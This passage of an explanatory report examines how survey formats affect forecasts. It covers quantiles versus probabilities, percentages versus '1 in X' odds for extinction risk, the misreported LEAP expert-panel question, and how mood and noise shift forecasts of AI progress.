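Questions that can be answered within months are more informative. For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the dollar's value in rubles on May 31, 2024. In the quantile format, people named five values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling at or below. The survey's fixed-probabilities question has the same format, with years in place of rubles. In the probability format, people divided 100%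 among five ranges, from "less than 80" rubles to 95 or more.

The participants answered five rounds of forecasting questions. The first and last rounds used the same two sets of questions but swapped the formats, so everyone got a score in each format in both rounds. If a format measures skill well, people who score well in it in the first round should also score well in it in the last. The correlation between first-round and last-round scores was .58 for quantile answers and .26 for probability answers.

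Similarly, accuracy in the middle three rounds accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last rounds when people gave quantiles, but only 17% when they gave probabilities. Quantiles also produced more consistent scores within single sets of six questions. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people who score well on one question score well on the others, ranged from .54 to .76 for quantiles and from .06 to .56 for probabilities.

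Part of this advantage may come from the scoring. Zhu and colleagues had to use a different rule for each format, and their simulations showed that the rule for probabilities can make it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Nearly everyone scored well when a quantity ended up about where people expected. When it ended up far from there, only poor forecasters who had happened to put an extreme probability on the right range could get a perfect score.

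The preprint of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (which counts 36 questions, while the conference poster describes 30) also reports more errors and more signs of confusion in the quantile format. The five values should rise from the 5% blank to the 95% blank. Some people entered them in reverse, and others entered numbers that rose and then fell like a bell curve, as if they were supposed to enter how likely something was in each blank. In the AI survey, however, the clearest signs of confusion came from people who gave probabilities, so the page layout and instructions may matter as much as the format.

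This study is a good reason to use quantiles to find the best forecasters. It is much weaker evidence about AI dates, because a format can rank people reliably and still bias their answers. If naming years made everyone report half the number of years they really expect, the best-informed people could still come out ahead in every round, and the correlation could stay high, while the group's median date was far too early. Zhu and colleagues compared how consistently each format separated good forecasters from bad ones. They did not report whether forecasts in either format tended to be too high or too low, which is what matters for the AI survey.

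Exchange rates also differ from AI milestones because the dollar will certainly have some value in rubles on May 31, whereas HLMI may never arrive. In addition, dividing 100% among ranges is a different task from giving three cumulative probabilities.

### Scoring the formats against milestones

Some of the AI survey's forecasts can now be checked against what happened. In early 2023, Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks from 2016, while the median forecasts implied about 9. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Making every forecast 1.5 times later worsened the score to 0.27, and making every forecast 1.5 times earlier worsened it to 0.29.

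Levermore used only the answers from people who had named years, because the other group's earliest date, ten years after the survey, had not arrived. His result suggests that naming years didn't make the dates much too early, at least for short-run tasks. But when a date fell between two of a group's answers, he used the lower probability, so he was in effect scoring a somewhat later forecast than people had made. He also had to judge for himself what had been achieved, and he counted only what AI developers had made public.

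The ten-year predictions were for 2026, so the two formats can now be compared, though there does not seem to be a published comparison yet. The median probabilities for ten years ahead add up to about 13 of the 32 tasks. The medians from people who named years imply about 18, if we draw straight lines between their dates and count anything past a 90% date as 90%. Levermore's total was already 10 in early 2023, and AI has become much better at writing and mathematics since then, so the 2026 total may well be closer to 18 than to 13.

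One milestone in mathematics arrived far earlier than researchers had expected. The 2023 survey asked them when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". There are seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050, 27 years after the survey. In September 2026, less than three years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

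The 27 years combine answers from both formats, so we can't use them to tell which format was closer. We can compare the formats on a related task from 2016, which has a separate median for each. The task was for AI to routinely and autonomously prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals. The people who named years put a 10% chance on this within ten years, and the people who gave probabilities put it at 5%. If we count the task as achieved by 2026, the Brier penalties are 0.81 for the 10% forecast and about 0.90 for the 5% forecast, so naming years was closer, although both forecasts were poor.

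When something happens sooner than nearly everyone expected, the question format that produces earlier dates scores better, because a higher probability of early arrival always gets a smaller penalty. This would be true even if the format worked by making people careless. Automatically halving everyone's estimate of the time remaining would have scored better still.

The early arrivals are also not independent tests. A general advance in AI's mathematical ability could bring forward the theorem task, the open-problem task and a third task about the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates. Three wins for the format that gives earlier dates would then reflect a single surprise about the pace of AI.

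Tasks that AI learns later than people expected have the opposite effect, which can be larger. The people who named years put a 90% chance on AI folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee by 2026, and the people who gave probabilities said 55%. Levermore judged that AI could not yet do this in early 2023. If it still couldn't in mid-2026, the penalties would be 0.81 for naming years and 0.30 for giving probabilities, a difference more than five times as large as the one for theorems. A fair comparison has to score every task on the list, including those that took longer than people expected.

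## Percentages or odds: an experiment on extinction estimates

Both formats in the AI Impacts survey use percentages, but people can also write a probability as "1 in X", loosely called odds, so that 5% becomes 1 in 20. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and collect forecasts, asked college graduates about human extinction both ways. Their median answer was 5% when given as a percentage and 1 in 15 million when given as odds, although the format shouldn't affect how likely anyone thinks an event is.

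### The tournament and its follow-up survey

The graduates were a comparison group for the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI, counts 169 participants, of whom 80 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, and 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

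FRI put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and US, and their medians fell between those of the experts and the superforecasters. It then went back to the same sample with a new format. This time it first showed people ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then had to fill in a value for X so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of extinction by 2100. These were the medians:

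| Extinction by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Graduates, as a percentage | Graduates, as 1 in X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

For extinction from any cause, the graduates first answered 5%, or 1 in 20, and then 1 in 15,000,000, which is 750,000 times smaller. For extinction caused by AI, they first answered 2%, or 1 in 50, and then 1 in 30,000,000, which is 600,000 times smaller.

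The drop is only about five percentage points, less than the 20-point gap between formats for HLMI within 20 years. But ratios matter a lot when the stakes are this high. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government would have reason to spend enormous sums on prevention if it believed the percentages, but very little if it believed the odds.

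The odds also contradict the percentages the graduates had given for 2030. Their median chance of AI causing extinction by then was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the chance they later gave for 2100. The chance for 2100 should be at least as high as the chance for 2030, because it includes extinction by 2030.

The graduates' estimates of the relative risks were much steadier. In percentages, they put extinction from any cause at 2.5 times as likely as extinction caused by AI, and in odds, at twice as likely. These are only ratios of medians, but they suggest that the graduates had a rough idea of how the two risks compared but very little idea of how large either was.

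### The number format or the examples?

FRI changed the number format and added the examples at the same time, so its results fill only two of the four cells below:

| | No examples | Examples of known probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | 5% | ? |
| **1 in X** | ? | 1 in 15 million |

The graduates were also answering for the second time. Some may have guessed that FRI was asking again, with a list of rare events, because their first answers were too high.

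The examples alone could have had a large effect. In an interview about the survey, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director said that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. Someone who has answered 2% and then learns that 1 in 300,000 is the chance of dying from lightning may realize that her answer was 6,000 times as high, and much higher than she meant.

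But examples can also suggest what kind of number to write. FRI later repeated the exercise without the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number on the list. Karger wasn't sure whether they were badly miscalibrated or just trying to communicate that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depended on where FRI ended the list.

Examples can raise an estimate too. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to about 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped here, but he said nobody knows yet whether comparisons help on average.

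In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader expected the number format to matter even with few examples, because people mostly see odds used for very rare events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for events like elections, where either side could win. The same reader said that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low while 1 in 1,000 sounds high. If so, someone who thinks extinction is "possible, but extremely unlikely" will give a much smaller probability when answering in odds. Another reader thought the examples probably mattered more than the format.

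Some evidence from psychiatry suggests that number formats matter by themselves. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked 409 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely various patients were to harm someone within six months of leaving the hospital. Their average estimate was lower when they answered with frequencies (how many such patients out of a given number) than with probabilities. At any given likelihood, the clinicians also thought a patient posed a higher risk if they had expressed that likelihood as a frequency. This matches the reader's intuition about 1 in 1,000, although a frequency scale isn't quite the same as "1 in X".

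FRI could run a crossed experiment that tests percentages and odds, each with and without examples. It would randomly assign new participants to one of these four versions and ask each person only once. Any examples shown to people answering in percentages would also be in percentages, so the lightning example would be given as 0.0003%. A sample of 912 would give 228 people per version.

Suppose percentages without examples again gave 1 in 20, percentages with examples gave 1 in 20,000, and odds without examples gave 1 in 15,000. Then the examples alone would have cut the estimate by a factor of 1,000 and the format alone by a factor of 750. Multiplied together, these make 750,000, so two separate effects could explain the whole gap. If each change did little by itself but both together still produced 1 in 15 million, the combination would have to be the cause.

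A useful fifth version, similar to one a commenter suggested, would use odds and give only fairly common examples, such as rolling a five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If people then gave answers close to 1 in 100, they would probably be choosing a position on the list rather than estimating a probability.

None of these versions would show which answers are closest to the truth, because testing accuracy requires rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger said in 2024 that his collaborator Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on low and middling probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts, but Karger didn't know whether that result would hold up.

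Rodriguez objected that there are past data on lightning deaths but none on AI-caused extinction. Karger agreed that the difference is important and suggested working up to the extinction question through intermediate ones, such as the chance that lightning kills a random person fifty years from now, for which past data are still relevant but less so.

### Would experts change their answers too?

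The reader who expected a large format effect also asked whether the high estimates of AI risk were "merely an anchoring bias artifact", since percentages draw people toward numbers between 1 and 99. An FRI employee, speaking personally, replied that the effect was probably weaker in the tournament because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities.

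The reader agreed but wasn't very reassured, because a much weaker effect could still be huge. If the public's answers fall by nearly six factors of ten, experts' answers could fall by only three and still go from 2% to 1 in 50,000.

Nobody seems to have published a test comparing odds with percentages among superforecasters or AI experts. Karger said in September 2024 that FRI hadn't done one. In an earlier post about FRI's plans, Morris proposed testing whether top forecasters can make consistent judgments about tiny probabilities, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the right answer. Morris also suggested asking forecasters whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison value, such as the risk of being struck by lightning, instead of asking for a number.

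The closest evidence about experts comes from an earlier study, *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* (Slovic and Monahan, 1994), which described eight invented patients to 137 forensic mental health clinicians with a median of 12 years in practice. The clinicians estimated the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. Seventy used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The other 67 used a scale with more options for small probabilities, down to "less than 1 chance in 1,000", and a top option of "greater than 40%".

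The clinicians' average probability was 41% on the ordinary scale and 19% on the scale with more small options. Among university students, who judged 32 patients, the averages were 44% and 12%. The clinicians' experience may have helped a little, but the choice of scale still clearly affected their answers. Some of the drop may have come from the new scale's cap rather than its extra small options, although Slovic and Monahan counted every answer above 40% as 70%.

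As with the graduates, the comparisons changed much less than the numbers. The clinicians put the patients in nearly the same order on both scales (the correlation between the average ratings was .99) and called about a third of the cases dangerous whichever scale they used. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the probabilities as points on a rating scale, where only the order means anything.

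Training doesn't seem to be an easy fix. In the 2000 study, Slovic and colleagues taught some of the professionals how to make such judgments, but those professionals still gave lower estimates when the scale had more small options.

Superforecasters may do better than clinicians, because they have made many numerical forecasts and seen the results. They were also willing to use very small percentages. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction was 0.0001% (1 in a million) by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100. The AI experts' medians were 0.02% and 3%. This counts against the idea that percentages confine people to numbers between 1 and 99. It doesn't show that their answers for 2100 would stay the same in a different format, though, because the graduates had also given a tiny percentage for 2030.

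The argument from considered views is also weaker than it looks. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to change either side's views. But people can resist arguments and still be sensitive to how someone asks the question. Karger also recalled an expert who took a forecast from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. An expert who has memorized a figure of 10% can easily convert it to 1 in 10, so she would give the same answer in both formats. But if the original author arrived at the figure by thinking in percentages, the format could already have affected it.

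My best guess from this evidence is that the effect is smaller among experts than among the public, but its size among experts is unknown. The researcher survey's extinction questions can't settle this, because they varied in wording but all asked for percentages.

### Small probabilities and near years

The choice between percentages and odds probably matters most when probabilities are very small. Chances of 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and 1 in a billion all fall between 0% and 1%, so on a percentage scale they all look like almost nothing. Few people have experience that would help them tell these apart. An even chance, by contrast, is equally familiar as 50% or 1 in 2.

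The clinicians' answers fit this. For the three patients they considered least risky, the average probabilities were 15%, 22% and 26% on the ordinary scale, and 3%, 4% and 5% on the scale with more small options, about a fivefold drop. For the two riskiest patients, the averages fell from 62% and 63% to 35% and 38%, less than a twofold drop.

People can mean very different numbers when they call a risk "low". Karger recalled a *New York Times* podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. Asked whether she meant there was no chance, she put it at maybe 15%.

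Rounding can add to the problem. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 7 of 163 tournament forecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at exactly 0%. Some may have thought it impossible, and others may have rounded down. Nobody can answer zero in the "1 in X" format, because no value of X gives it.

An AI timeline has the same difficulty in its first few years, when the cumulative probability may still be close to zero. In the 2023 researcher survey, the median probability of full automation of labor within 20 years was 2%. If researchers had answered in odds, that median might have been 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, even if their beliefs were the same. No one has tried this with timelines, so the size of the effect is a guess.

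The AI experts in the tournament did disagree far more about earlier dates. Most of their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 fell between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, but their estimates for 2030 were spread over about ten orders of magnitude. Some of this spread must be real disagreement about how soon AI could become dangerous, though some could also come from people choosing different numbers for "almost no chance".

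The median year should be much less sensitive. If a forecaster lowers her probability for next year from 2% to 1 in 10,000 and leaves the rest of her curve alone, her median year stays the same. But for someone deciding whether to prepare for arrival next year, the risk is now 200 times smaller.

Asking for the year by which the probability reaches 10% avoids tiny numbers, but it leaves out the years before that. Morris's suggestion to use comparisons seems more promising for those years. A forecaster could say whether arrival by the end of next year is more or less likely than rolling two sixes (1 in 36), and then compare it with rarer events. The order of the comparisons might still influence her, so researchers would have to vary it.

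The lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. Most of those questions were not about tiny probabilities, and scores are little help in judging such forecasts anyway. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 2% gets a Brier penalty of 0.0004 and a forecast of 1 in 10,000 gets almost zero. To find out whether events with a stated chance of 1 in 10,000 happen that often, researchers would need tens of thousands of such forecasts.

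## An expert-panel question that was misreported as a probability

In June 2025, FRI began surveying a large group of experts about AI every month. In an early question about the speed of AI progress by 2030, it asked them to predict how they and their fellow panelists would later describe that progress. FRI reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but it hadn't asked for the chance of either.

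The project is called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and a paper of the same name (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first three surveys. These drew full or partial responses from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. FRI also surveyed 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. It pays experts about $167 per survey and offers prizes for accuracy.

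The question about progress came with three long scenarios for the end of 2030. They describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI handles almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Rapid advances that improve on existing technology | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
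| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept | Pulitzer-caliber novels |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

FRI then asked: "At the end of 2030, what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress "as best matching the general level of AI progress?"

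### Predicted votes and probabilities

Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 30% likely. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect on average is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34%.

She doesn't think the share will actually be 34%, though. She thinks it will be either 90% or 10%, and 10% is more likely. If she took the question as a request for her single best guess, she would answer 10%. FRI scored the answers by their squared error, which rewards giving the average, but she would have had to work that out herself. Her answer therefore depends on how she reads the question:

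| What she thinks the question asks | Her answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 30% |
| How likely is "rapid" to get the most votes? | 30% |
| What share of votes should "rapid" get on average? | 34% |
| What share of votes is "rapid" most likely to get? | 10% |

The average share equals her probability if she expects the panel to be unanimous and right. The more disagreement she expects, the further apart the two can be. For example, suppose all the experts expected a fifth of the panel to choose a wrong scenario, with those votes split evenly between the two wrong ones. The table shows what probabilities would then produce the reported averages (moderate progress gets the remaining 49%), and what they would be if two-fifths of the panel chose wrongly:

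| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted share of votes | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Implied probability if 20% choose wrongly | 25.7% | 55.7% | 18.6% |
| Implied probability if 40% choose wrongly | 20% | 72.5% | 7.5% |

These are only illustrations, and the numbers would change because more of the wrong votes would probably go to the neighboring scenario. But a predicted share of 23% could reflect quite different probabilities of rapid progress, and FRI didn't ask how much disagreement people expected.

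### How critics found the error

Murphy and colleagues released their report on November 10, 2025. In its summary, they wrote that they had asked whether "the average LEAP panelist" would say the world was in each scenario, which is not quite what they had asked. They then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios.

Within days, Yarrow Bouchard criticized the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Bouchard first objected to the scenarios themselves, but on November 14 added the exact wording of the question and noted that the report had presented predicted percentages of panelists as probabilities. On November 20, Bouchard compared the problem to an election forecast. A forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that he has a 55% chance of becoming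 president. His chance could be 70%, 80% or 90%, and we can't tell which from the vote share alone.

One of the report's authors at first defended giving the results as probabilities, arguing that the panel's later judgment would serve as the outcome. The author agreed to add that each number was for the scenario "best matching" reality, and planned to make the reliance on the panel's judgment clearer in the paper. By December 2, FRI had changed both the report and its own forum post. In the corrected text, the average expert predicts that "23% of LEAP panelists will say" the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Bouchard credited another forum writer, titotal, with convincing FRI of the mistake.

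The new text accurately describes the question, but it doesn't show which question people thought they were answering. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, has said he misread it. Others probably did too, since the researchers who wrote the question also mixed up the versions, and respondents had to read more than three pages of scenarios. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped another question, about AI in schools, because so many people misinterpreted it.

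### Why ask experts to predict other experts?

FRI had a decent reason to ask about votes. Many LEAP questions, such as how much electricity AI will use, have answers that someone can look up later. But no official statistic measures whether AI progress was "rapid", and people may disagree about it in 2030. If FRI treats the panel's vote as the outcome, which forecasters call intersubjective resolution, it can score everyone's forecasts and pay for accuracy.

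Offering a prize for correctly predicting colleagues' answers also gives people a reason to set aside their own quirks, such as a tendency to call almost any outcome "rapid".

The disadvantage is that the answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. A forecaster who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance and trust the panel to recognize it if it happens. Or she may be sure that progress will be moderate and expect half the panel to exaggerate. FRI could distinguish these cases by first asking how likely she thinks each scenario is, and then asking her to predict the vote. Most readers want the first answer, although FRI couldn't score it objectively.

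A later LEAP question does ask for a probability, but it is still about the panel's opinion. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute [FRI], 2026) covers an April and May 2026 survey that asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. FRI defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

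The median expert gave this an 80% chance. People also gave dates *assuming* that it would happen, and the experts' median dates were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%.

These answers would also be easy to misreport. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the chance assuming agreement has to reach 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. On a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 answers, that happens in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but someone who quoted 2050 as the experts' median year would be about seven years too early.

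### Whether the slow scenario was too fast

Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress, close to AGI or AGI itself. Respondents had no option for a world in which AI barely improves. Bouchard worried that people would treat the three scenarios as a guide to what was plausible, and would raise their forecasts as a result.

People disagreed widely about how much progress the slow scenario involves. In their summary, Murphy and colleagues described it as a "plateau at close-to-current levels". The report author who replied to Bouchard said some panelists thought AI had already reached it.

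The author also pointed out that people only had to choose the *best* match, so "slow" covers anything slower than the slow scenario. The instructions included a warning that reasonable people might disagree with the labels, and other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Bouchard replied that none of this prevents anchoring, because people can fully understand the options and still be influenced by them.

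Bouchard reports that another commenter, Benjamin Tereick, argued that the answers showed no sign of bias from the wording. Bouchard replied that we can't tell how much the wording matters when a question is asked in only one version, and cited FRI's experiment with percentages and odds to show how much it can matter. I think Bouchard is right. The other LEAP questions don't help much, because they ask about different things, such as AI's effect on society by 2040. But this also means that nobody has shown that the scenarios raised the forecasts.

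Part of the slow scenario has turned out to be too slow. It says AI systems will rarely find new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, but in September 2026, Live Science reported that OpenAI had published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, found by AI agents. Household robots may develop much more slowly. If AI in 2030 is far ahead of the slow scenario in mathematics but behind it in housework, panelists will have to decide which matters more, and they may well disagree. In that case, the predicted share of votes could be a poor guide to the probability anyone assigns to a scenario.

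FRI could test the effect of the options by showing a random half of the panel a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves after 2025. Anyone who expected this should already have counted it as slow, so the new option should take votes almost entirely from "slow". If the predicted share for "rapid" also fell, from 23% to 17% for example, the choice of scenarios would be affecting the forecasts. The report's author said that LEAP would include tests of framing, but didn't say whether they would cover this.

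### Checking answers for contradictions

A related survey changed the wording of the question and added a safeguard against inconsistent answers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Both the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published it as a working paper.

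It used LEAP's three scenarios but asked for the probability that each would be "the most commonly selected option" among a panel of experts. The forecaster in the example above would answer 30% for rapid progress, the same as her own probability, because she expects the majority to be right. The instructions also told people to consider both how AI might develop and how experts might disagree about it. The economists' averages were 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid.

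Karger and colleagues also asked for economic forecasts, such as annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), both overall and assuming each scenario. This let them look for contradictions. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress. One of the three scenarios has to be the best match, so her overall forecast must be between 2% and 3.5%, and an answer of 4% would contradict her other forecasts.

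The researchers checked that the scenario probabilities added up to 100%, and they had seven further checks for the economic forecasts, including the one described above. In another, they checked that unemployment and the shares of three broad groups of jobs didn't add up to more than 100%. They used some of the others to find answers that were merely surprising, such as growth above 30% a year, or an effect of AI opposite to the one that more than 85% of respondents expected.

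One check was too lenient to be of much use. It compared the overall forecast with the average of the three scenario forecasts, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities, and flagged a gap of more than five times the overall forecast. Someone with an overall growth forecast of 2.5% could have a weighted average as high as 15% without being flagged.

The researchers emailed experts and superforecasters whose answers had failed a check, explained the problem and invited them to revise. Nobody had to change an answer that reflected a real belief, and the researchers paid another $50 to people who spent substantial time on the review. They didn't contact members of the public. They then removed a person's forecasts for an economic outcome only if the overall forecast was still outside the range of the scenario forecasts.

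The paper's main charts include only people with usable forecasts for both 2030 and 2050. The sample sizes in those charts show how many people this requirement removed.

| Group | Respondents | Removed for GDP growth | Removed for labor force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 5 (7%) | 9 (13%) |
| AI experts | 52 | 5 (10%) | 5 (10%) |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 3 (8%) | 4 (11%) |
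| General public | 401 | 140 (35%) | 175 (44%) |

The public's failure rate is much higher, but the comparison isn't fair because only the other groups had a chance to fix their mistakes. More of the experts may have contradicted themselves at first than their final answers show.

The revisions and removals together made little difference to the group medians. The economists' overall growth forecast stayed at 2.5% for both 2030 and 2050, and their 2030 forecast assuming rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. The growth forecasts that changed most were those of the public and the superforecasters for 2050 assuming rapid progress, which moved by half a percentage point. Forecasts of labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, changed by about one percentage point at most.

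None of these checks could have caught the confusion in the original LEAP question, because someone who gives her own probabilities instead of predicted votes still enters three numbers that add up to 100. To catch this, FRI would also have to ask her how likely rapid progress is, what share of the panel would choose "rapid" if it happened, and what share would choose it if it didn't. If she answered 30%, 90% and 10%, her predicted average share should be 34%. If she entered 30% instead, the same as her own probability of rapid progress, she probably misread the question.

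## The same person on different days: mood, noise and averaging one's own answers

A forecaster can read a question correctly, pass every consistency check, and still give a different answer a week later. Nobody seems to have published a study of how much this happens with AI timelines. Such a study could put forecasters in different moods before asking them about AGI, or ask the same people the same question a few days apart. The evidence that timelines vary from day to day comes from testimony like Cotra's and from research into other kinds of judgment.

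In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish occasion noise from stable differences between people, such as one judge always giving longer sentences than another. Mood, tiredness or whatever the person had just been thinking about can cause occasion noise.

### Sad, frightened and angry forecasters

In a 1983 experiment, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a short newspaper report of a tragic event and then estimate how common various risks were. The sad story raised people's estimates for many different risks. The increase was no larger for risks that resembled the one in the story, contrary to what Johnson and Tversky had expected. A happy story lowered the estimates by about as much.

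This is good evidence that mood was responsible, rather than something people learned from the story. A story about a fatal fire might reasonably convince someone that fires are more common than she thought, but it gives her no reason to raise her estimate for leukemia.

Mood affects people's estimates of probabilities as well as frequencies. In *Mood effects on subjective probability assessment*, Wright and Bower (1992) found that happy people gave higher probabilities to good events and lower probabilities to bad ones, while sad people did the reverse. Psychologists call this mood congruence, and they considered it well established by the time *All Negative Moods are Not equal* reviewed the research.

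Mayer, Gaschke and colleagues (1992), in *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect*, also found the effect when they studied people in whatever mood they were already in. A happy person, for example, tends to think good weather is more likely. The three studies had 202, 1,065 and 524 participants, the last group being a statewide sample outside the laboratory. These samples are large, but cheerful people may differ from gloomy people in other ways, so the experiments with induced moods are better evidence about cause.

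The effect of a bad mood depends on the emotion. Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and angry people gave optimistic ones. This held both for people who were already fearful or angry and for people made so by the researchers. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Lerner and Keltner's explanation is that angry people tend to feel sure of what is happening and able to do something about it, while fearful people do not.

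The same pattern appeared after the attacks of September 11, 2001. According to ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003), people who were mainly angry generally rated the risk of further attacks lower than people who were mainly afraid. Anger and fear also affected estimates of everyday risks, such as catching the flu.

A bad mood could move an AI timeline in either direction. If mood congruence applies, someone who dreads advanced AI should think it more likely to arrive soon when she is sad, and someone who looks forward to it should think it less likely. In a survey of thousands of researchers, these shifts would partly cancel out, so the median could stay the same while individual answers moved a lot. They wouldn't cancel out if an alarming news story put most respondents in the same mood during the week of the survey.

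We also can't tell how large the shifts would be. Participants in the mood experiments judged things like illnesses and the weather, which most of them had probably never tried to forecast carefully. Someone who has worked on AI timelines for years may be harder to sway. But she can't look up a base rate for AGI as she could for house fires, so her mood might affect her answer more.

### How much of forecasting error is noise?

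Mood is only one source of noise. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) estimated the total noise in geopolitical forecasts by dividing forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Lack of information is a failure to pick up on signs of what will happen. Noise is variation in the forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome.

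They illustrate this with coins. A forecaster must give the probability that two tosses will both be heads. She sees the first toss but mistakes an unrelated coin for the second. She says 100% if both coins she saw landed heads, and 0% otherwise. She says 100% a quarter of the time, which is how often two heads come up, so she has no bias. The variance of her answers is 0.1875. Their covariance with the outcome (how much the two move together) is only 0.0625, and the remaining 0.125 is noise.

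Satopää and colleagues applied their model to a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011. They chose yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and looked mainly at forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They estimated that removing all the noise would cut a typical group's Brier score by about 50%, removing all the bias would cut it by about 25%, and perfect information would account for the rest.

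The tournament's organizers had tried several ways to improve forecasts. They randomly assigned some people to a course in probability and some to teams, and each year they put the top 2% of forecasters together as superforecasters. The table shows how much each change in noise, bias and information lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score:

| Comparison | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
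|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals with training, compared with individuals without | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Trained teams, compared with trained individuals | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecasters, compared with trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

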